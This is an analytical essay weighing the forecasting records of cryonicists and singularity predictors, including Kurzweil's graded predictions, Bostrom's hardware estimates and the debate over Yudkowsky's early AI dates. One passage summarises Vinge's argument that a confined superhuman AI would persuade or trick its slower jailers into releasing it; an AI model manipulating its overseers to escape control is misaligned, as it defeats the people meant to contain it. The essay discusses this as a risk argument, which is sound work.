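Harris had already helped to write a checkable forecast. In February and March 1988, he and Mike Darwin, a former president of Alcor, published "The Future of Medicine" in two parts in Alcor's newsletter, *Cryonics*. They looked about 20 years ahead, described cryonicists' record of foreseeing the broad direction of medicine as "very good", and invited readers to laugh at a list of predictions from 1967.

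| Prediction in 1988 | Expected by | Situation at the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons do more and more abdominal surgery through small incisions | No exact date | They did so routinely |
| Doctors treat a few cancers with antibodies that carry toxins | Early to mid-1990s | The first such drug reached the US market in 2000 |
| Chemists design many new drugs to fit the enzymes of microbes | About 2008 | They had done so for HIV, but few new antibiotics had appeared |
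| City emergency rooms have "death reversal units" for people whose circulation stopped up to an hour ago | Late 1990s | Ordinary CPR was still standard |
| Effective treatments exist for most autoimmune diseases | Mid to late 1990s | Only some had them |
| Donated organs last two to three weeks outside the body | About 1998 | Surgeons still had a day or two at most |
| Drugs partly rejuvenate the brain | Early 2000s | None existed |

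Darwin reviewed the article 24 years after writing it and found the experience "profoundly depressing". He thought he had arguably done worst on reviving the brain after its blood supply stops, which was his own speciality. He was a little hard on himself about drug design, because the HIV drugs fit that prediction well. But the failed predictions included most of the advances that would have saved people from dying.

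Darwin blamed regulation. In 1999 he and his colleagues had announced that dogs could recover from more than 16 minutes of cardiac arrest without neurological damage, and 13 years later doctors still had no drug to treat that kind of injury in people. This is a weak excuse, because he had already warned in the 1988 article that regulation and cost would slow medicine down. He may also have published dates he did not believe. He recalled thinking as he wrote the article that almost none of what he predicted would happen in 20 years, but that he had to come up with something.

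The 2008 observer could therefore find a forecast with dates, made by cryonicists, that had largely failed. The two men who wrote it had assumed too quickly that hospitals would have what a laboratory might achieve, much as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did with nanofactories. But this was one article, neither man was prominent in the AI debate, and they didn't predict when anyone would revive a frozen person. Harris's estimate for revival, made a year later, was much more cautious.

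### What the experts thought in 2008

An observer looking for expert opinion would have started with the Society for Cryobiology, the professional body for scientists who study living things at low temperatures. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (ciphergoth, 2010), a blog post, reproduces the Society's policy statement, which said that "cadaver freezing is not science" and that nobody yet had the knowledge to revive a whole mammal after freezing. A 1982 by-law allowed the Society's governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse membership to or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing the dead in anticipation of reviving them.

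The statement was right about existing knowledge, and cryonicists agreed, since they were relying on future technology. It contained no estimate of how likely that technology was to arrive. The by-law also made the field's apparent unanimity less informative, because a cryobiologist who privately gave cryonics a 10% chance of working had a good reason to keep quiet.

In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) tells the cryonicists' side and warns readers that he writes as one of the "generals". He says several cryobiologists were friendly in the 1960s. Arthur Rowe, who became known for comparing belief in cryonics to believing you can turn hamburger back into a cow, gave advice by phone in 1968 on how to freeze a patient. Darwin also attacks a 1980 letter in which the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky told Californian regulators that enzymes digest the body's cells very soon after death. He cites a 1972 experiment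 on poisoned cells in which most of the compartments holding these enzymes were still intact after four hours. This answers Persidsky's claim but does not show that memories survive freezing.

About 60 scientists eventually signed an open letter supporting cryonics, first issued in 2004. They called it a credible possibility that cryonics, under the best conditions, could preserve enough of the brain for eventual revival. The signers included Merkle, Minsky and Bostrom, so the letter was partly the same community endorsing its own views.

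The technique had also improved. Ice does much of the damage in ordinary freezing, and vitrification avoids it by replacing much of the water in the tissue with chemicals that harden into a glass. In 1988 Darwin and Harris expected this to be extremely difficult for whole organs, and thought other ways of storing them were more likely to work. Fight Aging!'s *The Masses Who Don't Have To Die* reported in December 2008 that the most advanced cryonics used vitrification, with far less damage. But the chemicals are toxic, and nobody had restored a vitrified human brain to life.

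In the most impressive result, the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy and his colleagues vitrified a rabbit's kidney, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, which lived for 48 days with no other kidney. They published the details in 2009, so the 2008 observer could not have read them.

### Kidneys, brains and memories since 2008

In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had vitrified rat kidneys and stored them for up to 100 days. They warmed the kidneys evenly by filling them with iron oxide nanoparticles and heating the particles with a magnetic field. Five rats received these kidneys and lived on them until the experiment ended after 30 days. This is an advance for transplant medicine, but cryonics requires more than restoring an organ's function, because a revived brain must also retain what the person knew.

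Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Fahy described in 2015, preserves brains better than any other method but kills the tissue. They first pumped in glutaraldehyde, which holds the tissue in place by bonding its proteins together, and then vitrified the brain. Under an electron microscope, the connections between neurons in rabbit and pig brains looked well preserved. Nobody could revive such a brain just by warming it, so the method is useful only for emulation or for repairs far beyond present technology.

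In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists whether preserved brain structure could hold memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The typical respondent gave a probability of about 40% that memories could in principle be extracted from a well-preserved brain, though the answers varied widely. Kendziorra runs a cryonics company, so he had an interest in the outcome. The question also concerned good laboratory preservation, which is much better than a patient who dies unexpectedly and far from a cryonics team can count on.

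Even so, 40% is hard to reconcile with the view that cryonics is absurd. Replacing Hanson's 80% for the quality of freezing with 40% would halve his total to about 3.4%, which is still far above one in a billion. The Society for Cryobiology removed its by-law in December 2017 and adopted a new position statement the following year. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle points to evidence that memory in simpler animals survives vitrification, but nobody has yet shown this in mammals.

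### Overconfidence or a willingness to gamble?

If cryonicists thought revival was likely, they were more confident than the evidence allowed, and they might have been overconfident about AI too. If they thought cryonics would probably fail but was still worth the price, an observer could question their priorities but would have less reason to distrust their judgment of facts.

Some advocates sounded very sure. Merkle gives a probability of 85% or higher and quotes the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's "at least 90%". But Merkle's figure assumes good preservation, no dystopia, and nanotechnology that develops more or less as expected, which excludes most of what could go wrong. Yudkowsky endorsed cryonics in *You Only Live Twice* (December 2008), partly as a way of taking the value of every human life seriously. In *Normal Cryonics* (2010), he called parents "lousy" if they could afford to sign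 up their children and did not, and said he no longer believed their excuses. This criticism assumes that the chance of success is not tiny, since parents who had thought about it and put the chance at one in a million would have had a good excuse.

Surveys of LessWrong readers, all from after 2008, show what the wider community believed. Respondents estimated how likely an average person frozen today is to be restored to life, assuming no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. In *LessWrong and cryonics*, Gwern pooled 3,920 responses from 2009 to 2014. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 21%. The correlation between this probability and how close respondents were to signing up was only 0.27.

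In the 2013 survey, 93 newcomers gave cryonics an average 21% chance of success, and none of them had signed up. The 134 most experienced members gave an average of 15%, yet 13% of them had signed up. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who ran the survey under the name Yvain, suggested that experienced members were more willing to act on a small chance. Another reader found that experienced members who had signed up gave an average of 26%, compared with 12% for those who had not. So optimism did matter, but most people who signed up did not expect success. In one early survey, 39% of the 36 people who had signed up put the chance below 10%, and only 8% put it above one half.

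The 2023 survey showed a similar pattern. The median was 5% among people with no interest in cryonics, 10% among those considering it and 17.5% among those who had signed up. People who wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it were the most optimistic, at 30%.

These results fit a willingness to gamble better than overconfidence. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that people sign up because their friends have. Long-standing members had spent years in a community that promoted cryonics, and they were probably older and better able to afford it. Most readers never signed up. Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counts 47 members of cryonics organisations among 2,565 respondents, or just under 2%. That is a small share for a supposed article of faith, but far higher than the share of the world's population, since only about 2,500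 people are signed up worldwide.

The surveys cannot show whether 10% was a reasonable estimate. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, collects detailed estimates from six people, including Kaufman, with odds ranging from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. One person put the chance that they don't at zero, and Kaufman put it at 95%. He had been more hopeful until he read a detailed comment on LessWrong, so at least one member of the community changed his mind in response to a good objection.

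People's willingness to gamble on cryonics should affect how observers interpret their warnings about AI. Someone who will pay for a 5% chance of revival may also campaign against a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the campaign alone does not show that the person thinks a catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still advocate cryonics in *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They treat the two gambles differently because cryonics customers risk only their own lives, whereas AI developers are risking everyone's.

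## Which dated singularity predictions had failed?

By the end of 2008, none of the best-known dates that transhumanists had set for the singularity had passed, though Yudkowsky had given some earlier, less prominent ones. The forecasts that had clearly failed were decades old, and most came from the founders of academic AI research. One of them, Herbert Simon, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

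| Forecaster | Year | Claim | At the end of 2008 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Failed | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | Failed | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Researchers largely solve AI within a generation | Failed | Failed |
| Hans Moravec | By 1992 | Computers match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years | Met, on his own estimate of that power | Met, on some higher estimates too |
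| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open | Open |
| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | There is a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | An AI can pass as human by 2029 | Open | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity comes in 2045 | Open | Open |

### What Vinge and Bostrom committed themselves to

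Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) began by predicting that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. A prediction can't fail if its deadline keeps moving, so Vinge was more specific and put the arrival between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge was less exact about what would have to happen. The new intelligence might be a computer, a network together with its users, a person closely linked to a machine, or a biologically improved human. Having four routes makes the event more likely but also makes the forecast harder to score. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so a generous judge might count the forecast as correct without any breakthrough in AI.

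Vinge said that if the singularity was not coming, improvements in computer hardware would slow in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the work of designing it. An observer checking this in 2008 would have found mixed evidence. Chip makers had largely stopped raising the clock speed of their processors, but supercomputers kept getting faster because engineers used more processors at once. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept to his original dates. He thought hardware was still following the path Moravec had projected, and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

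Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, showed more of his working. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying four rough figures:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^17 operations a second. Moravec had estimated only 10^14, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling that up to the whole brain. The fastest computer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, so computers had to become about 67 times faster to reach Moravec's figure, which takes about six doublings. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected computers to reach that figure between 2004 and 2008, and to reach 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

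These hardware forecasts were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by October 2005, and supercomputers passed the higher one in the late 2010s. Bostrom was much less sure about software. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them by about 2012. In postscripts of 2005 and 2008, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI. The postscripts gave readers evidence that he had been right about hardware, which followed a steady trend, but no such evidence about software.

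In the 2008 postscript Bostrom also explained that outlining "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 did not mean there was no case against it. All things considered, he gave it a probability of less than 50%, so he thought it more likely that nobody would build a superintelligence by the end of 2033. He gave this estimate ten years after the paper, so it may have been a retreat, but he gave it 25 years before the date. It was also a far weaker claim than the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's "almost certainly".

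### The promises that had already failed

AI researchers were too optimistic from the start. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Dartmouth conference of 1956 among its five case studies. The conference's organisers, including Minsky, had proposed that about ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The deadline for Simon's twenty-year prediction passed in 1985. Minsky's deadline of a generation is harder to date, but it had surely passed by 2008.

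Good's forecast was milder. He called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, which could mean a probability of only 55%. Someone who gives ten events a 55% chance each should expect four or five of them not to happen.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who expects human-level AI soon, whether or not they also believe in cryonics. Simon, at Carnegie, and Minsky, at MIT, were leading figures in their field when they made their forecasts. Minsky later spoke at the Singularity Summit, but he did not get his optimism from the Extropians, who formed two decades after his forecasts. An observer who had already lowered the probability of early AI because of these failures should not have lowered it again when transhumanists repeated the mistake, because the base rate for AI forecasts already included it.

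Bostrom defended the field by arguing that the early researchers could not have succeeded, because their computers were about as powerful as an insect's brain. He quoted Moravec's explanation that researchers were stuck at about a million instructions a second for several decades because their budgets fell as fast as the price of computing power. They used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, and $10,000 by the late 1980s. Personal computers then reached 10 million instructions a second in 1993 and over 100 million in 1997.

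The explanation is plausible, but Simon and Minsky did not give it as a condition of their forecasts, and a forecaster can usually find an excuse afterwards. It can be tested, though, because if weak hardware held AI back, progress should have followed once researchers had strong hardware. On Moravec's estimate, the largest computers had been powerful enough for three years by the end of 2008, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines. So the explanation had become less convincing by 2008 but could not yet be ruled out.

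### How accurate was Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In December 2008, shortly before the first predictions fell due, Yudkowsky, whose institute had Kurzweil on its board, drew attention on Overcoming Bias to a list of them and remarked that it was not looking good. One reader counted nine of the 31 items as right on a generous reading and two on a strict one.

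People who graded Kurzweil later disagreed even more.

| Grader | What they graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% entirely or essentially correct | 3% wrong or ten years off |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct | 2% |
| Nine volunteers for Stuart Armstrong | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
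| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | Predictions for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
| 34 volunteers for Armstrong, 2020 | 105 predictions for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 67% false or weakly false |
| Dan Luu, a programmer, 2022 | 59 predictions from several books | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil called the predictions missing from his own rows (about 3% in January and 12% in October) partially correct. The remainder in the volunteers' rows is mostly "cannot decide" answers.

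The number of predictions depends on who counts them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in a book where he had counted 108 nine months earlier, and in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same material into 172. The way predictions are split can change the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Kurzweil was half right if these are two predictions, but wrong if they are one, because local roads staying the same was the easy part.

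The graders also treated deadlines differently. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years late, because the book set out its predictions by decade. He defended his forecast of telephones that translate speech by saying that phone apps for this had appeared by the end of 2009. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie points out that Kurzweil had forecast common use, which the existence of a new app does not establish.

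Kurzweil often interpreted his own words just as generously. He counted his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct, partly because people wore iPods on their sleeves. He also stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, though he cited a forecast that the newest kind would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

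Rennie's best example comes from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, that was false. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, the prediction was probably too easy to deserve credit, because this was already happening and smartphones and tablets were on sale.

None of the percentages properly accounts for how hard the predictions were. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong asked his later volunteers to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong thought this was less trivial than it looks, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Luu thought most of Kurzweil's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that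 the economy would not collapse.

Luu's figure of 7% comes from a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence of his accuracy. Luu read each prediction strictly as written and marked four of 59 correct. Including some borderline items would have raised this to seven of 62, or 11%. The figure isn't directly comparable with Armstrong's because Luu graded the predictions alone and his sample mixed predictions for different years.

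Luu also found a problem with how people use Armstrong's results. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors judged 12% of the predictions true, but that figure is the share of 3,078 individual votes. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105, or about 3%, came out as "true". Averaging hides disagreement, however, because a prediction that half the volunteers call true and half call false comes out as "cannot decide". Armstrong later published the average and the amount of disagreement for every prediction in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, which is more informative than either total.

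Whether 7%, 24% or 42% is good depends on how well someone else would have done. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His readers asked how often predictions like these would come true by chance, and nobody could say. One suggested asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with. Another thought this would still make Kurzweil's job look too easy, because thinking of a prediction can be harder than judging it.

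Two findings do not depend on a base rate. The first is that Kurzweil scored himself at least twice as high as anyone else in the table did. Armstrong and his volunteers were hardly hostile to predictions about AI, since he worked in Bostrom's institute at Oxford and recruited them through LessWrong. The second is that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. Graders rated 52% of the 2019 predictions plainly false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, including an "all-enveloping tactile environment" and phone calls so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

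Kurzweil was therefore overconfident and usually expected things too soon. This is a good reason to expect the events he dated to 2029 and 2045 to come later than he said, if they come at all. His record was better on some subjects than others. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, with several predictions about speech recognition and translation coming true just before their 2019 deadline. Few people in 1999 could have predicted this by extending the trends in those fields.

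### The open dates in 2026

Kurzweil's deadline for an AI that can pass as human is the end of 2029, three years away, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Vinge's predicted range ends at the end of 2030. None of these predictions has come true or failed yet, but the dates look much less fanciful than they did in 2008. AI systems can now hold long conversations on almost any subject and write working software from a plain request, which no machine could do then.

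The forecasts also have different standards. The easiest to meet is passing as human in conversation, which language models can already do in many short exchanges. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, good sense and dealing with others. High scores on mathematics or programming tests do not meet that definition. Vinge thought the singularity was essentially a runaway process in which greater intelligence produces still greater intelligence, so a highly capable machine that did not lead to more intelligent ones would not meet his standard.

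Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about when AI will match people at all intellectual work, with some expecting it within a few years and others around the middle of the century. They disagree partly because they define the milestone differently, since a machine that can do most office tasks will arrive sooner than one that can outdo the best professionals in every field. Vinge and Kurzweil could turn out to be about right if the earlier forecasts hold, but if the later ones do, Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date for a human-like machine would both be too early.

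A predicted date can prove right even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. According to Rennie, Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-like AI by reverse engineering the brain, whereas today's language models learn mainly from enormous amounts of text. In 1998 Bostrom favoured machines that learn over machines that people fill with facts by hand, and AI did develop through learning. But he thought that backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks by correcting their errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections.

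### What does a missed date count against?

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI by type, and some types are conditional. One of their examples is Hanson's claim that *if* people build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment. A delay in building such an AI does not refute that claim. The AI risk claim is also conditional, and none of its five propositions contains a date.

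As with molecular assemblers, a missed date lowers the probability that anyone will ever build the machine, but not the probability of a catastrophe if somebody does. Suppose somebody in 1965 was 90% sure that people would one day build Good's ultraintelligent machine, and 60% sure that they would do it by 2000. When 2000 passes without one, the probability becomes

P(ever, given not by 2000) = [P(ever) − P(by 2000)] / [1 − P(by 2000)] = (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75%

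The fall from 90% to 75% is modest, but it would be larger for a forecaster who was more confident about the date. If the same person had been 85% sure that the machine would arrive by 2000, the probability of its ever arriving would have fallen to 33%. Confident deadlines are therefore risky, and Bostrom's caution in 2008 protected his other claims as well as his reputation.

Vinge's 1993 argument about the danger did not depend on his dates, so a critic could not refute it by showing that 2030 was too early. In response to people who hoped to confine a superhuman machine and use only its answers, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way to persuade or trick the jailers into letting them out. A critic could reply that the machine might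 not want to leave, or that engineers could build a better prison.

Dates matter most to the claim that safety work should start early. If human-level AI was a century away in 2008, researchers might have done better to wait until they knew what kind of machine they had to make safe, but if it was twenty years away, waiting was dangerous. An observer who thought Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates were several decades too early therefore had some reason to see the problem as less urgent, but little basis for ruling those dates out, because the failures of Simon and Minsky showed that experts were bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, not that it would always take longer than people thought.

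## Should Yudkowsky's early predictions count against his later arguments?

In 2001 Yudkowsky estimated that his own team would build an AI more intelligent than any human between 2005 and 2020. Holding this forecast against his later warnings is not guilt by association, because he made both, and both were about AI. But it is uncertain whether his judgment at 21 is a good guide to his judgment at 29, his age at the end of 2008, and whether someone who is wrong about when AI will arrive is also unreliable about what it will do. His record also concerns only him, so it can't discredit Good, who published his argument 14 years before Yudkowsky was born.

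### Nanotechnology by 2010, AI by 2020

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) quotes the two clearest cases in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was 19 or 20. He believed Drexler expected nanotechnology to arrive in about 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology because of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse", and thought civilisation would eventually either create a superintelligence or destroy itself. The date was wrong, but the claim about misuse remains untested because nobody has built the technology.

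The second is the Singularity Institute's 2001 estimate that its AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". These were two of a series of dates. The ages in the table are based on the birth date in Timelines Wiki, 11 September 1979.

| When he wrote | Age | What he expected or hoped for | At the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 17 | The singularity in about 2025 | Open |
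| 1999 | 19 or 20 | Nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest | Open |
| September 1999 | 19 or 20 | AI in 2020 without him in charge; he would like it by 2005 | Forecast open, hope missed |
| October 1999 | 20 | A hope that the Institute would be testing an AI in July 2007 | Missed |
| 2001 | 21 or 22 | The Institute's AI between 2005 and 2020 | Open |
| January 2002 | 22 | The singularity between 2005 and 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Open |

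All of these dates have now passed. The first came from a calculation in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter to a man whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed. Yudkowsky assumed that computers performed 10^12 operations a second, that the brain performed 10^17, and that computing power doubled every 18 months. Computers would then take about 25 years to catch up. After that, machines would do the research themselves, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before:

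18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Computing power would therefore become infinite three years after machines caught up, in about 2025. No physical quantity can grow like this for long. Yudkowsky called the arguments "actually totally implausible" in the same letter, but he also told the man that human history would end in less than thirty years.

Yudkowsky moved his date for the singularity earlier, whereas forecasters often push their dates back as they approach, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did. In *Re: Singularity?* (September 1999), he gave 2020 as the date if he was not "running things". A month later, in *The next 100 months*, he set out a timeline he hoped for, with the test in 2007. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he told Fehlinger that he now expected the singularity so soon mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a Beowulf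 network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs a huge number of them working at once. He thought a fast computer could do much of the same work one step after another, with far less total power. The idea was reasonable to explore, but he used an untested theory of how the brain works to move his predicted date for the end of human history 17 years earlier.

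### Was it only a guess?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that the 2001 estimate was not very confident. The Institute had called it "only a guess" and said it depended heavily on funding. Habryka thought the range looked more like a 70% confidence interval than a 90% one. He also thought it wasn't crazy to predict in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive by 2020, since computing and AI research might have progressed much faster than they did.

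Yudkowsky sounded surer in his messages. He told Fehlinger that 2025 was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on it happening by then, but advised him to keep paying his mortgage because the range of possible dates still went up to 2020. When another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked where he had published the design, the project plan and the evidence, he replied the next day that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it. He had not yet raised the money, hired anyone or designed the AI in enough detail for engineers to start work.

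He later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. This sounds closer to a 90% interval than to Habryka's 70%, and the difference affects how much the failure should count. Suppose a sceptic in 2001 thought there was a 90% chance that no such AI would exist by 2020, which is what happened. If Yudkowsky's range was a 70% interval, he gave that outcome a 30% chance, and the result favours the sceptic's judgment by 3 to 1. If it was a 90% interval, he gave it 10%, and the ratio is 9 to 1. Calling the estimate a guess makes the failure less serious, but doesn't remove it.

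Yudkowsky once wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 if somebody gave him $100 million a year, about 250 times the Institute's yearly budget in early 2008. Lack of money might therefore excuse the missed date, but it doesn't explain why he thought he knew how to build the machine. Garfinkel also cites the documentation for Flare, a programming language for the Institute's AI project, in which the Institute promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. He admits that he hadn't properly read the technical papers Yudkowsky wrote in those years, but he knew of no promising later work that built on them. Yudkowsky's more serious mistake was therefore overestimating his own insights into AI, and the early dates were one result.

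### What Garfinkel concluded from the record

Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought newcomers were accepting this view partly because Yudkowsky had written it. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and took the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. But he claimed that Yudkowsky's probabilities deserved no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time.

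He gave six examples. Besides the two failed predictions, they were:

- Yudkowsky's confidence, in a debate with Hanson that began in 2008, that a small team with little computing power could cause a sudden intelligence explosion;
- his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive;
- his use of "coherence arguments", which infer how advanced AIs will behave from theorems about rational choice;
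- his apparent failure to acknowledge this mixed record.

Only the first two are forecasts that had clearly failed. In the others, Garfinkel judged that Yudkowsky had been too confident, and a reader who found the underlying arguments convincing would disagree, as Habryka did. He still expected sudden progress, considered the coherence arguments sound, and put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 50%. He also pointed out that you can't ask people to admit errors in beliefs they still hold.

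Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would give a more favourable impression. A list of someone's worst predictions can show that he is fallible, but not how often he is wrong. To learn that, a reader would need to know how many predictions he made, which nobody in the discussion had counted, and how other people did on the same questions.

After the discussion, Garfinkel listed four changes he would make to the post. He would either defend his claim about how much weight to give Yudkowsky or drop it, because the post did little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He would explain that the examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists for another purpose. He would say more clearly that great confidence in a sudden AI takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s, when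 its advocates had not yet answered many possible objections. He would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or remove it.

He still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and described Yudkowsky as having made one at each stage of his career. Habryka replied, fairly, that the only two examples that were strong evidence came from the same, very early stage. The early forecasts are good evidence about Yudkowsky in about 2000, but the evidence that he was still overconfident years later depends on disputes that had not been settled.

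### Can he disown what he wrote?

On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Habryka compared criticizing the 1999 essay to criticizing somebody's school essays. When Habryka was at school, he believed that each nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in a given year.

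Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison, pointing out that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. Another commenter thought this reflected well on Yudkowsky, since acting on an unusual belief is better than holding it and doing nothing. That may be true of his character, but acting on the prediction also shows that he meant it, which makes it better evidence of his judgment than an idle remark would be.

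The disavowal doesn't cover all of Yudkowsky's later statements either. He repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 in *Re: When Singularity?* on 22 January 2002, three weeks after the cut-off. Garfinkel mentions a broader statement in which Yudkowsky disowned all his work before 2003. That would cover the 2002 message, but not a recruitment document, written by 2005, in which Yudkowsky still seems to have thought that a very small team could build a general AI using his latest theory.

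One commenter noted that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a track record, but Habryka answered that visibly learning from a mistake makes a person less likely to repeat it. In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote to the SL4 list that he had been mistaken earlier in his life about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He had once rejected the third proposition of the AI risk claim, that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and he later became its best-known advocate. The change also went against his interests, because it meant that his own project to build a superintelligence quickly might destroy the world instead of saving it.

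Yudkowsky returned to his early errors in posts on Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Garfinkel had the impression that such writing explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about AI's goals, but not why his predicted dates had been wrong. Garfinkel had found nothing about what Yudkowsky learned from the failed nanotechnology forecast.

Habryka pointed to a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky discusses the predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself. Yudkowsky credits his younger self with having been plainly wrong in a way he could notice, instead of protecting himself with vague forecasts. Giving dates does make errors easier to notice, but that doesn't explain why he had been so sure of them. He later called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". His reluctance may show that he had learned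 from his mistakes, but it also gives readers fewer predictions to check.

### Good questions and bad probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. People who break new ground have to make large claims where nobody has reliable methods, and Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry". More cautious people may have clean records only because they never made such claims. Ngo thought the main reason to defer to someone on such a subject was to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky was one of the best thinkers in the world by that measure.

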